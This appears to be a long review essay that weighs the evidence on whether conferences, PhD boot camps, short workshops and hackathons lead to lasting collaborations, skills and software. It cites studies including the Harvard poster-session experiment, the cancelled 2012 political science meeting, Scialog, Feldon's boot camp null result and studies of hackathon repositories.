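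Of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room, 19 (0.28%) applied for a grant together, compared with 33 (0.16%) of the 19,962 pairs who had attended on the same night in different rooms. The first rate is about 75% higher. At the lower rate, 11 of the 19 pairs would have applied together anyway, so the evidence for the effect rests on roughly eight extra pairs. The effect is statistically significant at the 5% level or only at the 10% level, depending on which other factors Boudreau and colleagues adjust for.

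Two people who write an application together within weeks of meeting may not keep collaborating. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the publications of 306 of the same scientists from 2013 to 2018. On average, sharing a room made no detectable difference to the number of papers a pair wrote together. But the average pair wrote only 0.03 joint papers, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of two-thirds.

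Lane and colleagues emphasise differences between kinds of pairs. Those who talked and whose clinical fields partly overlapped wrote about 1.2 more joint papers, while those from the same field wrote about one fewer. The first figure is weak evidence because its 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 and partly overlapping pairs made up only 1.9% of the sample, or about 80 pairs who had shared a room.

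The result for people from the same field contrasts with Boudreau and colleagues' earlier finding that the effect on joint applications was especially strong within a clinical field. If both findings are right, the pairs that looked most promising after five weeks were the ones the meeting helped least, or even harmed, over six years. Lane and colleagues suggest that people in the same field come to see each other as competitors. An organiser who counts proposals in the month after an event could easily misjudge which introductions were worth making.

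People also learned from each other without writing anything together. Lane and colleagues compared the standard subject terms that librarians attach to medical papers. Among pairs with moderately similar interests, those who had talked later took up more of each other's earlier subjects than those who had not. The difference was about six terms per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper carries. This effect is modest, but the poster session lasted only 90 minutes.

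### A conference that never took place

In late August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting, with less than 48 hours' notice according to *Lost in the Storm*, The Iceberg's summary of research on the cancellation. Thousands of political scientists missed the conference for reasons unrelated to their ability or ambition, which makes the cancellation almost as good as random assignment for studying the meeting's effects.

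Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, assembled data on 17,467 academics and used difference-in-differences. They took the change in co-authorship among people due to attend the cancelled meeting and subtracted the change over the same period in a comparison group that the cancellation did not affect, which removes the effect of anything that altered political scientists' habits in general. They found that the cancellation made a person 16% less likely to write an article with someone else who had been due to attend. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the researchers found 548 joint papers, 76 fewer than the 624 they expected.

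This study is probably the best evidence that an ordinary short meeting leads to finished joint work, because it measures articles rather than intentions to collaborate. It is less clear how the meeting does this. Old collaborators also use conferences to plan their next paper, so some of the missing papers may have come from existing partnerships. The study also counts only papers written with other attendees, and someone who missed a potential co-author at the conference may have written a paper with a colleague at their own institution instead.

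The cancellation most affected people at distant institutions and in closely related areas, according to Times Higher Education. The effect on people in closely related areas seems to conflict with Lane and colleagues' finding that same-field pairs wrote fewer papers together after meeting. Harvard researchers in the same field may compete for local resources, while specialists who work far apart may have no other occasion to meet. The cancelled political science meeting is therefore the closer comparison for a young field whose researchers are scattered.

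### How teams form at Scialog meetings

A third group of studies uses Scialog, a series of small conferences that the American foundation RCSA (Research Corporation for Science Advancement) runs to create new collaborations. About fifty early-career scientists and ten senior ones spend three days in discussion groups. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and write proposals for seed money. Before the conference, everyone reports how well they know everyone else. Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021, *Catalyzing collaborations*) analysed the first meetings of four Scialog series, which included 4,897 pairs of participants who could have teamed up.

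The researchers measure contact by the time two people could spend listening to each other. In a session of T minutes with N people, a pair gets 2T/N effective minutes. Half an hour in a group of four counts as 15 minutes, and 75 minutes in a group of twelve counts as 12.5. Pairs who ended up on the same proposal had 63% more effective time together than pairs who did not.

The organisers assigned groups using a computer program, not at random. The program searched for schedules that mixed disciplines, methods and genders and separated people who already knew each other. It found many nearly equally good schedules, any of which the organisers could have used. For one conference, Zajdela and colleagues combined the 50 best alternatives for the larger sessions with the 50 best for the small groups to make 2,500 alternative conference schedules. If contact had no effect on who teamed up, the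 pairs who did so should have had about as much contact under the real schedule as under a typical alternative. The real schedule gave them more contact than over 99% of the alternatives did.

Among pairs who had not known each other at all, about 13% of those who shared a small group went on to write a proposal together, compared with 1.7% of those who did not share one but would have under another schedule. The odds of a joint proposal were 8.7 times as high for pairs who shared a group. This is fairly convincing evidence that sharing a group leads to joint proposals, though weaker than random assignment would provide, because the organisers chose the final schedule by their own criteria.

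Zajdela and colleagues also propose a model of how contact turns into a team. Let P be the probability that two people will collaborate, and let i be the intensity of their contact at a given moment, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum possible). In the simplest version

dP/dt = S·i·(1 − P) − W·P·(1 − i)

S is the rate at which contact strengthens the connection, and W is the rate at which the connection weakens without contact. While two people talk, P rises towards 1. When they stop, i is 0, so only the second term remains and P decays towards 0. The model therefore implies that people eventually forget each other completely, which is too pessimistic.

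The preferred version of the model adds memory. Without contact, P can settle at either a low level, for near-strangers, or a higher one, for people who remember each other, with a barrier between the two. Contact lowers the barrier and, above a critical intensity, removes it. If two people talk intensely for long enough, they move to the higher level and stay there after the session ends, but they may drift back if they only sit in the same large room. The model treats prior acquaintance as a small, constant amount of contact.

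*Catalyzing collaborations* reports that this version beat seven simpler models at all four conferences. The margin was smallest among the astrophysicists, who knew each other best, and a model that used only prior acquaintance did nearly as well there. Zajdela and colleagues fitted the model separately to each conference and judged it on the same data, so part of its success comes from the fitting. The model's "memory" only has to last until participants write their proposals at the end of the same conference.

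The same pattern is stronger in groups of three. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) compared the 52 trios who wrote a proposal together with 113,908 who did not. It distinguished trios who had all sat in one session from trios in which three, two or only one of the possible pairs had met separately. Half an hour in a session of three was associated with 22 times the odds of a joint proposal, while the same amount of contact between only one pair was associated with 2.4 times the odds. The starting odds were about one in 20,000, so even the larger increase raises them only to about one in 900. Zajdela and Landry say that these results are not causal evidence.

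### Small, large, online and in person

*Catalyzing collaborations* covers only in-person meetings. The pandemic moved Scialog online, which allowed an unplanned comparison between virtual and in-person meetings. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024) covers five virtual and four in-person Scialog meetings, as well as over 250,000 pairs of speakers from three large physics conferences.

Virtual and in-person meetings of similar size did about equally well at forming teams, according to RCSA. Assigned groups mattered more to team formation online, because people had few chances to talk over meals. Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025) reports that virtual meetings were only about half as good at building a community, and that in-person attendees got to know a larger share of the others. For a new field, getting to know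 fewer of the other attendees may matter more than the weaker community, since a weak acquaintance can become useful years later.

The virtual and in-person meetings are hard to compare because they differed in more than format. RCSA cut the virtual meetings from three days to two, gave participants a week afterwards to write proposals, and held them when people were tired of video calls. Even so, 80% of virtual participants submitted a proposal, compared with 88% of in-person participants.

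RCSA also reports that the small Scialog meetings were much better at starting collaborations than the physics conferences, which draw about 10,000 people. That is probably true, but the study measures collaboration differently in the two settings. It uses publication records for the physicists, while a Scialog "collaboration" is a joint proposal by people whom a foundation had invited for that purpose and offered money.

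RCSA funded 25 of the 109 proposals that teams submitted at the four meetings in the 2021 study. Zajdela and colleagues found no sign that earlier contact made a proposal more likely to win, and they left co-authorship to later work. The Scialog studies therefore provide good evidence about how people find partners at a three-day meeting, but almost no evidence about whether they still work together years later.

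The Scialog results also don't show that more contact produces more teams. Nearly everyone at Scialog submits a proposal with somebody. If sharing a group makes Ana more likely to team up with Ben, it may also make her less likely to team up with Carla, leaving the total number of teams unchanged. The Harvard experiment has the same weakness because every application needed at least two people. The study of the cancelled political science meeting comes closer to comparing a meeting with no meeting.

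### From employed researchers to newcomers

Nearly everyone in these studies already had a research career. CeMENT's early applicants were on average about three years past their doctorates. More than 90% expected to be in academia ten years later, and about 60% already had a mentor. They brought a paper or proposal to discuss. Someone who has just read their first book on AI alignment has no paper, no academic job and perhaps no clear idea of what the work involves, so two days of advice on publishing and tenure would be of little use to them.

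The 11-point effect on academic jobs shouldn't be carried over either. Three-quarters of the CeMENT sample held tenured or tenure-track jobs in a profession with hundreds of departments. In a field with few posts, the same improvement in people's work might lead to no extra jobs. There is a hint of this within the trial, where women who had started at unranked universities or outside academia gained about as many publications from the workshop as the others but were less successful at getting tenure. Ginther and Na call this a troubling puzzle and suggest that bias may play a part.

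There are also reasons to expect larger effects on newcomers. Contact at Scialog mattered most among people who knew each other least. Campos and colleagues found that papers by co-authors who had attended the same conference did better, most clearly for new teams and teams spread over several institutions. Newcomers have more to learn about who does what, and an introduction helps someone more if they know nobody. An alignment programme could run its own lottery to test whether the effects on newcomers are larger or smaller.

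Newcomers most obviously lack the standing to apply for grants on their own. At Harvard, two researchers without faculty posts could not apply for one of the main grants unless a faculty member joined them to lead the project. About 7% of the pairs who attended on the same night consisted of two postdoctoral researchers, but only one of the 52 pairs who applied together did. Two beginners who get on well at a workshop may still need a third person who is allowed to hold the grant.

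## Boot camps for doctoral students: the null result and the reply

Students starting a doctorate are much closer to beginners than CeMENT's economists were, and many universities send them to boot camps to improve their research skills. The most extensive independent study of these courses, *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017), found no benefit. It followed 294 students who began life-science doctorates at 53 American institutions in autumn 2014. Of these, 48 attended a boot camp (two days to two weeks) or a bridge programme (four to eight weeks) in the summer before or after their first year, and 246 did not. Over two years the researchers made 115 comparisons of the two groups' skills, publications and socialisation (how far students had taken on the habits and expectations of their profession), and found no detectable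 advantage for the 48 in any of them.

### How the study worked

Earlier evaluations had mostly asked participants what they thought of a course. Feldon and colleagues instead collected three research proposals or reports that each student had written alone, one from before the doctorate and one from the end of each of the first two years. Two raters with doctorates in biology marked each text independently, without knowing whose it was. They used thirteen criteria, such as testable hypotheses, suitable controls and sound data analysis. For each criterion they gave 0 if the student had not addressed it, 1 for novice work, 2 for intermediate and 3 for proficient, and they could add or subtract a quarter of a point. The researchers averaged the two marks. Agreement between raters was good, at 0.78 or more on every criterion, where 1 is perfect.

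The researchers also verified the publications that students listed, and surveyed students on their confidence, sense of belonging and relations with supervisors. They compared the groups after one year and after two years, and compared their gains. One set of comparisons adjusted for gender. A second set also adjusted for ethnic minority status, international status and undergraduate research experience. The researchers added these in case universities had mainly sent students they expected to struggle, which could hide a real benefit. If keener students signed up, the boot camps could instead have looked more effective than they were.

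Of the 115 comparisons, two were significant at the 5% level with the first set of adjustments and four with the second, and all of them favoured the students who had not attended. About six would be significant by chance if the groups did not differ at all, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The differences were far from significant even on the skills that boot camps taught most often, which were data analysis (26 of the 48 students), programming (23), experimental design (22) and academic writing (21).

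### The Carpentries' objections

The Carpentries, a largely volunteer organisation that teaches researchers programming and data skills in two-day workshops, published a reply by Word, *When Do Workshops Work?*. *When Do Workshops Work?* praises the repeated marking of students' papers but objects that the study treated very different programmes as one. A boot camp on grant writing may do nothing for students' statistics, and vice versa, so the average across both can look like failure even if each achieves its own aim. Word adds that 48 students is a small sample, and that the samples are smaller still if the students divide into groups of ten to fifteen with different aims.

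The force of this objection depends on how large an effect the study could have detected. Jakiela, in *Power Calculations*, gives the usual formula for the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true effect that a study has an 80% chance of finding significant at the 5% level:

MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(1 ÷ [P(1 − P)]) × √(σ² ÷ N)

N is the number of people, P is the share of them who received the training, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Measured in standard deviations, σ is 1. Here N is 294 and P is 48 ÷ 294, or 0.163, so

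MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(1 ÷ [0.163 × 0.837 × 294]) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

An effect of that size would lift an average student above about two-thirds of their untrained peers, which is a lot to expect from two weeks. The study would miss an effect of 0.3 about half the time and an effect of 0.2 about three times in four. A study with two equal groups would need 784 students in total to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.2. These figures are approximate because the formula ignores the adjustments, missing data and the grouping of students within universities.

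Pooling students with different training makes an effect even harder to detect. Only 26 of the 48 had training in data analysis. If that training raised only their scores, it would have had to raise them by about 0.8 standard deviations to lift the whole group's average by 0.44. Word's hypothetical groups of ten to fifteen are smaller than the real ones, since the typical student had covered about two of the four most common subjects, but the objection still holds for any single skill.

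It is less convincing as a defence of boot camps in general. If they had improved every outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, each comparison would have had about a 24% chance of reaching significance, and about 28 of the 115 should have significantly favoured the participants, but none did. Many of the outcomes overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 115 separate tests would be, but it still counts against a small benefit across all outcomes.

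Word's next objection is that doctoral students go on to take courses that cover much of the same material. Students who learned regression at an August boot camp may look no different by May from those who learned it in a November class. This is quite plausible. Feldon and colleagues cite a study of eight summer programmes for new undergraduates in Texas. The programmes slightly raised the share of students who passed mathematics and writing courses in the first semester, but the difference was no longer significant two years later. However, if ordinary coursework would have taught the students the same things anyway, the boot camp gave them little of lasting value. The objection is a better defence of short courses in subjects that no university teaches, as is usually the case in a new field.

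Word also doubts that students write much of substance in their first two years. This is a fair concern about publications, since even CeMENT's effect on them took five years to become clear. The study has two further limitations. Some students attended in the summer after their first year, so the first-year comparisons may count them as participants before they had attended. The analysis also leaves out 23 students who abandoned their doctorates, so it could not have shown whether boot camps persuaded more people to stay, which matters more to a field than their marks for experimental design.

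### What 530 former learners reported

Word argues that the Carpentries' own workshops do work, and cites a survey of 530 people who had attended at least six months earlier. In that survey, 77% said they were more confident with the tools they had learned, 65% said they were more confident working with data, and 54% said they had made their analyses more reproducible. Jordan, Marwick and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the Carpentries’ Long-Term Feedback Survey*, report that the share of respondents who did not use such tools fell from 17% before the workshop to 5% afterwards, while daily use rose by 14.5 percentage points.

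But about 15% of respondents were not using the tools they had learned, and only 27% said the tools had contributed to a paper, grant proposal or other academic writing. In the next year's results (The Carpentries, 2018), the share not using the tools was also 15%.

Even the headline figures depend on how one counts. The Carpentries' *Our long-term assessment results are in!* (2017) puts the share who gained confidence in working with data at 85%, not 65%. The lower figure probably divides by all 530 respondents and the higher one by the 400 or so who answered that question. According to the same announcement, the organisation had taught over 27,000 people, so the respondents were about 2% of everyone taught, although some of the others had attended too recently to qualify. The respondents were probably unusually loyal, since 26 of the 476 whose answers Jordan and colleagues analysed had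 become Carpentries instructors themselves.

Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that people may exaggerate their achievements and that satisfied learners are more likely to reply. They compared the answers with end-of-workshop surveys and found a similar pattern, but those surveys have the same weaknesses. Respondents also had to recall how often they had programmed before the workshop, by which time they knew what it was supposed to change.

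Word replies that self-report is a reasonable way to measure confidence, motivation and daily habits. This is partly right, since people know roughly how often they write code. But Feldon and colleagues also asked students to rate their confidence in research tasks, including data analysis, and boot camp attendees were not detectably more confident than the others. The greater weakness of the Carpentries survey is therefore its lack of a comparison group, which means it can't separate the workshops' effect from selection.

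### The same hours, spread over weeks

Both sides agree that people learn more from the same hours of teaching when those hours are spread out. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, combined 31 results from 22 reports on over 3,000 learners. Those who returned to the material after gaps of at least a day remembered more of it later than people who studied it in one block, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations (95% interval 0.31 to 0.77). The benefit comes from returning to the same material, perhaps because learners have to recall what they have half forgotten. A course that covers a new topic each week and never returns to old ones does not provide it. The results varied widely between studies, and none tested learners after more than 42 days.

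A small randomised trial compared schedules much like those a short-course organiser could choose. Teo, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized controlled trial comparing the effectiveness of mass and spaced learning*, taught medical students to place stitches under a microscope, either in one eight-hour day or in four weekly two-hour sessions. The groups did equally well during training and were about equally satisfied. A month later, a computer program scored the one-day group's stitches at 27.6 out of 35 and the weekly group's at 31.6. The one-day group had scored 27.5 on its first marked attempt, so further practice that day had produced almost no lasting improvement.

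This supports Feldon and colleagues' explanation of why students praise boot camps that do not help them: people judge a course by how intense it feels and are bad at predicting how much they will retain. The trial also shows a drawback of spacing out sessions. All 24 students in the one-day group finished, but three of the 18 in the weekly group missed sessions. Teo and colleagues left those three out of the results, which may make the weekly schedule look better than it is if they were the least committed. Groups this small are normal in this research, ranging from 9 to 24 people in comparable surgical studies, according to the review *Surgery and technical skill decay*.

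Some universities have instead moved to teaching one subject at a time in blocks of four to six weeks. Thomas, Muscat and Marland (2025), in *Building a Picture of the Block Model*, reviewed 138 sources on intensive courses, of which 62% reported better outcomes for students, such as higher grades. The reviewers work at Victoria University in Melbourne, which teaches this way, and they say that studies of long-term retention are still needed. Their findings need not conflict with the research on spacing, because a month-long block, unlike a weekend, leaves plenty of time to return to earlier material.

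This evidence shows that the same teaching usually works better when spread out, not that concentrated teaching is useless. Word accepts that a longer course is preferable wherever one is available. In a new field there often isn't one. An organiser in that position could hold a shorter event and use the hours saved for follow-up sessions that revisit the same material.

### One year of research or two

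Longer training does not improve every outcome. Vu, Arruda and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact*, compared two concurrent programmes at California State University, Long Beach. Both paid undergraduates to do research with a mentor and prepared them for graduate school. One lasted two years, and the other lasted one year and was for students who joined later.

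| Outcome | One-year programme (64 students) | Two-year programme (53 students) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | 9.7% | 26.1% | Yes |
| Won at least one award | 46.9% | 52.8% | No |
| Average grade at graduation (out of 4) | 3.64 | 3.66 | No |
| Entered a doctoral programme | 35.9% | 26.4% | No |
| Entered a master's programme | 37.5% | 34.0% | No |

Students on the two-year programme also rated their research skills higher and gave more talks at professional conferences. Some of their lead in publications must come from having an extra year to finish a project. They were no more likely to enter graduate school, the outcome closest to a research career. But Vu and colleagues did not assign students at random, and the one-year programme chose its students partly for their previous research experience. With 117 students, the study could also easily have missed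 a real difference in either direction. And a year of mentored research is far longer than any boot camp, so the result can't show that a week would do as well.

### From whether to how

By 2023 some of the Carpentries' defenders had become noticeably more cautious. Thirty specialists from ten countries had drawn up 14 recommendations for improving short training, revising them together until they agreed. Williams and colleagues, four of whom had contributed to Word's reply, report the results. They call the study by Feldon and colleagues the most extensive of its kind and write that the efficacy of short training "may be much lower than is commonly realized".

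The recommendations include training for instructors, tests of what learners already know, and shared systems for evaluating courses. They follow the "Bicycle Principles", named for their two cycles, one for every course and one for courses that organisers hope to spread. The principle most relevant to new fields is that a course should be catalytic, meaning it should enable people to keep learning by themselves. Williams and colleagues also advise against relying on short training alone for people who need complex skills or want to become proficient in a new discipline. All this is expert judgement, which the group offers as claims for others to test.

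That advice is awkward for anyone who hopes to turn outsiders into researchers in a week, and the null result is no reason to ignore it. The result makes large, general improvements in research skill unlikely, at least for doctoral students who will receive years of other training. A short course could still produce smaller gains in a single skill, or larger gains where it is the only teaching available. The result doesn't apply to workshops with a different aim, such as CeMENT, which advised economists on papers they had already drafted. The boot camp study also provides little evidence about recruitment to new fields, because its students had already chosen their field and none of the 115 comparisons recorded whether anyone moved to another.

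## What happens to hackathon projects after the event

Hackathons are easier to follow up than boot camps because most teams write software, and many leave it in a public online repository. The repository, usually on GitHub, records every change to the code as a "commit", so researchers can check whether anyone was still working on a project six months later.

### Most teams stop within a week

In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020) followed 592 projects from hackathons held in April and May 2018. They found the projects on Devpost, a website where organisers advertise hackathons and teams describe what they built. All the events were in person, and about 70% were student hackathons. The researchers downloaded the projects' commits in November, about six months after the events.

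Of the 592 projects, 35.3% had at least one commit after the event. The share fell to 17.1% by the sixth day and to 3.55%, or 21 projects, after five months. The paper's introduction gives the last figure as about 5%, which would be 30 projects. The lower figure is probably right because it comes from the results and corresponds to a whole number of projects. On their Devpost pages, 54% of the teams said they planned to continue, but these teams were not detectably more likely to do so than the others.

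In *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?*, McIntosh and Hardin (2021) examined all 11,889 American projects with GitHub repositories from the 2018–2019 season of Major League Hacking, a student hackathon league. Only 7% showed any activity six months after the event. About 77% of all commits came in the first week, and the average project had commits on three days.

The gap between 3.55% and 7% may reflect how long the researchers waited before collecting data. Nolte and colleagues collected theirs about a month after the five-month mark, so they would have missed a team that returned to its project after a year. By either figure, more than nine projects in ten stop within six months. But hackathons produce so many projects that even a small share can be many projects. Falk and colleagues report that Devpost lists almost 1,200 events for 2021, and 7% of McIntosh and Hardin's sample is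 about 830 projects from one league in one season. Some of the activity in these projects may be trivial, since correcting a spelling mistake also counts as a commit.

### Why a busy first week is a bad sign

Nolte and colleagues analysed the first six days separately from the following months because activity fell steeply at first and slowly afterwards. They first compared projects with commits in those six days to those without. Then they examined the roughly 100 projects still active after day six to see how soon each one stopped.

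The table shows the practical size of the main results, calculated from the paper's coefficients. Skill diversity is higher when teammates' skills overlap less. Skill match is the share of a project's technologies that the average team member already knew. That share was only about a quarter.

| Characteristic of the team or project | Odds of any work in the first six days | Rate of stopping after that |
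|---|---|---|
| One more technology in the project | 29% higher | no clear effect |
| Won one of two prizes among 20 teams | 5.3 times as high | no clear effect |
| Had started the code before the event | 2.1 times as high | no clear effect |
| Skill diversity one standard deviation higher | no clear effect | 20% lower |
| Skill match one standard deviation higher | no clear effect | 15% lower |
| Planned to find users or funding | no clear effect | 42% lower |
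| One more commit a day in the first six days | not applicable | 12% higher |

No factor had a clear effect in both periods. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because teams do two different kinds of work after a hackathon. Some polish their prototype for a few days and stop once it looks presentable. A team that has just won a prize, or that tried an ambitious mix of technologies and ran out of time, has good reason to do this and show the result to potential employers. A team that carries on for months needs members who can already use the tools, and it helps if they want something beyond a finished program, such as users.

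If this explanation is right, frequent commits in the first week are mostly a sign of polishing. The size of the commits also fits, because teams whose early commits changed more files at a time lasted slightly longer, and large changes are more typical of building than of polishing. Nolte and colleagues rightly warn organisers against discouraging early work, because the data don't show that early work causes teams to stop.

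The method may also partly explain the contrast between the two periods. The second analysis leaves out every team that gave up in the first week. The remaining teams without a prize presumably had some other reason to continue, so comparing them with the remaining winners could hide a lasting benefit of winning.

The results on skills and plans are fragile as well. Nolte and colleagues tested 18 characteristics on about 100 projects, and chance alone would make about one significant at the 5% level on average. The paper also states that teams with diverse skills are 71% less likely to stop, but that figure compares a diversity score of 1 with a score of 0, and no team scored above 0.8. Even the short-term analysis, which had far more projects, predicts poorly. It correctly classified 76 of the 99 projects in a test set, but guessing that every team would stop immediately would have been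 right for 74.

An earlier case study of a hackathon at Microsoft supports the general picture. According to Nolte and colleagues' summary, projects were more likely to continue if they extended an existing product, if the members' skills suited the task, and if the team looked for a suitable home for its work instead of perfecting the prototype. A company has an advantage here because it already pays people to maintain its products.

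### When other people use the code

Other people's software can also reuse a project's code after its creators have stopped working on it. Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off Events?*, looked for such reuse among 22,183 Devpost projects. They computed a hash for each code file, a string of characters that in practice two files share only if they are identical. They then searched for the same hashes in World of Code, a huge database of public repositories.

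The teams wrote 581,579 files of code during the events, and 167,781 of these (28.8%) later appeared in at least one other project. That share is surprisingly high given how quickly teams stop work, and Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that hackathons are not always one-off events. But almost 60% of projects had no files reused.

The method misses a good deal of reuse. If a programmer copies a file and changes a single space, the fingerprint no longer matches. The count also leaves out people who copy only a few lines or install a program as a package without putting its files in their own repository.

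On the other hand, it includes things that few people would call reuse. If a team abandons its hackathon repository and starts a new one, the files it carries over unchanged can count as reused, even if nobody else has looked at them. Reuse was most common soon after the event, and Mahmoud and colleagues think participants may have been putting their own files into other projects.

Identical files can appear even without copying, because programming tools generate standard files for new projects. If a hackathon team was the first to publish such a file, every later appearance counts as reuse of the team's code. This probably happened often, judging by the paper's totals. The reused files appeared in 1,368,419 projects, but only 8.85% of the files, or about 14,850, appeared in more than one project. The other 153,000 files can account for at most 153,000 projects. So more than 1.2 million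 projects, nearly nine in ten, must contain at least one of the 14,850 files. A few teams may have written something that popular in a weekend, but generic files are a more likely explanation.

Mahmoud and colleagues tried to identify generic files, and classed about 95% of the reused files as ordinary code. However, when they manually checked 100 files that their filter had classed as ordinary, 26 were generic.

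A stricter test is how much of the code reached established projects. Mahmoud and colleagues call a project large if it has more than six developers or more than 14 stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like. Of the reused files, 9.4% appeared in a large project, and these made up 2.7% of everything the teams wrote at the events. For the share of hackathon code that ends up in software other people care about, 2.7% is a better estimate than "a third", though it may still include some generic files.

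Organisers could probably increase code reuse with little effort by encouraging teams to add an open-source licence. Mahmoud and colleagues studied what makes reuse more likely in 13,008 projects. Of these, 77% had no licence, which generally means other people have no legal permission to use the code. Projects with an open-source licence or a larger team were somewhat more likely to have files reused.

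All these projects date from before 2021, when programmers still wrote most code by hand. AI tools can now produce a prototype very quickly, so a file's survival is probably a weaker sign that anyone valued the project.

### What repositories leave out

Most hackathon projects never enter these studies. Mahmoud and colleagues started with 60,479 projects, but only 23,522 linked to GitHub. A team that continues its work in a private repository appears to have given up.

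Ideas from a hackathon can also be reused without the code. When Mahmoud and colleagues surveyed hackathon participants, 31% of the 296 who answered the question said they had reused ideas from the event. The share was nearly the same whether their code had turned up elsewhere (32%) or not (29%), so code reuse seems to be a poor predictor of idea reuse. However, fewer than 3% of the people invited to the surveys gave usable answers, and those who replied may remember their hackathon unusually well.

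Scientists who run hackathons often care more about people than about code. Methods Blog's *The What, Why and How of Hackathons* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists building a community among the reasons for organising one. Participants may agree. *The value of hackathons in integrated knowledge translation (iKT) research* reports the views of 13 participants in a hackathon on lupus. Five mentioned professional networks or the ability to do more such work, and only one mentioned individual learning. These impressions don't show that the networks lasted, and a code repository wouldn't record whether they did.

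Some hackathons do not start a project that could continue. *Insights from the SwissRN Computational Reproducibility Hackathon 2025* describes an event where participants reran published analyses to see whether they got the same results. Part of the purpose was to give early-career researchers good habits before their routines became fixed. If it worked, the benefit will appear in papers they write years later on other subjects.

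As with the CeMENT workshop, the main effects may be on careers, and finding them would require following people instead of projects. Wikipedia also uses short events to attract newcomers, and Nolte and colleagues cite research that found attendees rarely kept contributing.

### Adding to software that already exists

Student hackathons attract people who want to try something new, while scientific ones often bring together specialists who share a problem that will outlast the event, so more of their work might be expected to last. Organisers' accounts often end too early to show whether it does. The Software Sustainability Institute's *First science paper hackathon: how did it go?* reports that teams had produced five draft papers and two software tools by the end of the event, and that some had already arranged to meet again. At a hackathon co-sponsored by the American atmospheric research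 centre NSF NCAR, one of nine teams made a program for modelling wind farms run 20 times as fast in a difficult case. Such an improvement can stay useful even if the team never meets again, provided the program's maintainers adopt it.

A hackathon in December 2006 relied on maintainers in this way. Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees had more than 300 programs to choose from, but many couldn't read one another's files, so each researcher had to write their own converters. *The 2006 NESCent Phyloinformatics Hackathon* (Lapp, Bala and colleagues, 2007) describes how 26 software developers spent five days on this problem at the National Evolutionary Synthesis Center (NESCent) in Durham, North Carolina.

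Before the event, the organisers invited developers of the programming toolkits that biologists already used, and collected 19 examples of analyses that researchers wanted to run. At the event, the group identified the missing software that prevented each analysis, set aside the questions that needed new research, and chose six targets. Two biologists were on call to answer questions, and one participant worked only on documentation.

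The new code went directly into the existing toolkits. BioRuby, which had almost no support for evolutionary trees, could now read two standard formats for them. GARLI, a popular tree-building program, was about to get a sturdier shared file reader in place of its fragile one. A year later, Lapp and colleagues reported that participants had written much more code since the event.

Most hackathon projects end because the team doesn't stay together. This arrangement avoids that problem because the toolkit's maintainers look after the code. In this case, several participants were also the toolkit's developers.

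New tools built at hackathons are harder to sustain after the event. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) helped run a series of hackathons in which each team tries to build a working tool in three days. According to F1000's *Fast-paced scientific development*, many teams also finish a manuscript within days of the event. But after the first few events, the organisers wrote in *Closing gaps between open software and public data in a hackathon setting* that the next challenge was getting other researchers to update and improve the software.

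Having some code beforehand is not enough to keep a project going either. In the Devpost sample, a quarter of teams had started their repository before the hackathon. These teams were more likely to work on it in the week after the event, but among projects that lasted beyond that week, theirs if anything stopped slightly sooner. Unlike a folder of code that three students set up the week before, the toolkits at NESCent already had users and people who felt responsible for them.

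### Coming back to the same work

A team without an existing program can build one over several events. *Hacktive Matter* (Valentine and Robertson-Anderson, 2025) describes how a collaboration across five sites did this in three yearly hackathons. The collaboration studies networks of protein filaments that move by themselves, similar to those that give living cells their shape. Its raw data are microscope videos of tens of gigabytes each. The researchers had first tried to coordinate without a hackathon by asking each laboratory to measure the same quantity, such as how fast a network contracts, but the laboratories used different methods and their results were hard to compare.

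The first hackathon therefore consisted largely of tutorials on one method of analysis and discussions of what words such as "noise" and "resilience" meant to physicists, engineers and statisticians. It ended without a continuing project. For the second, the organisers invited only ten people, all with programming experience. A month beforehand, they sent out ten videos and asked everyone to propose ways of measuring certain properties. Three groups then wrote code for the most promising proposals.

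At the end of the second event, the participants also agreed on tasks for the following weeks. They kept meeting online and rewrote code from three programming languages into one. Two participants were due to present the software at a conference the next spring, and Valentine and Robertson-Anderson say this deadline spurred progress. At the third hackathon, people with little programming experience tried the software on their own laptops and quickly found faults in it. In two days the software went from three yes-or-no measures to more than ten numerical ones. A smaller group refined it over the next few months and released it under the name BARCODE.

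Valentine and Robertson-Anderson believe the software couldn't have been developed without the hackathons. That is plausible, because the same collaboration had already failed to coordinate the work by ordinary means. But the three events lasted about a week in total, and participants did much of the work in the two years around them. They also had a strong reason to continue, since they needed the software for their own research. The surveys add little evidence of lasting effects, because only 12 or 13 people answered each year, and they did so at the end of the event, when over 80% expected to use what they had learned within a year.

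Running hackathons repeatedly can also build an organisation. In 2015 some senior students at the University of São Paulo organised a hackathon for beginners. It had 50 places, but 28 people registered and 13 came. The organisers still founded a group called CodeLab, which ran programming courses, study groups and more hackathons. *The Journey of CodeLab* (Ferreira, Miranda and Goldman, 2024) traces the group's growth over 15 competitions up to 2020. The second competition attracted 550 registrations in three days. Participants joined CodeLab and helped to organise the next events. At its peak in 2019, the group had 90 active members on several campuses.

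The choice of event affected who came. After CodeLab held a hackathon for women, organised by an all-female team, women made up 36% of participants at its next general event, up from an average of 22%. More events were not always better, though. In both 2016 and 2017, CodeLab held a second edition of its main hackathon less than three months after the first, and more than half of the students selected for the second did not turn up. The short gap was probably not the only reason, because the women's hackathon and a data science event were also held close together in 2019, and most of the selected students came to each.

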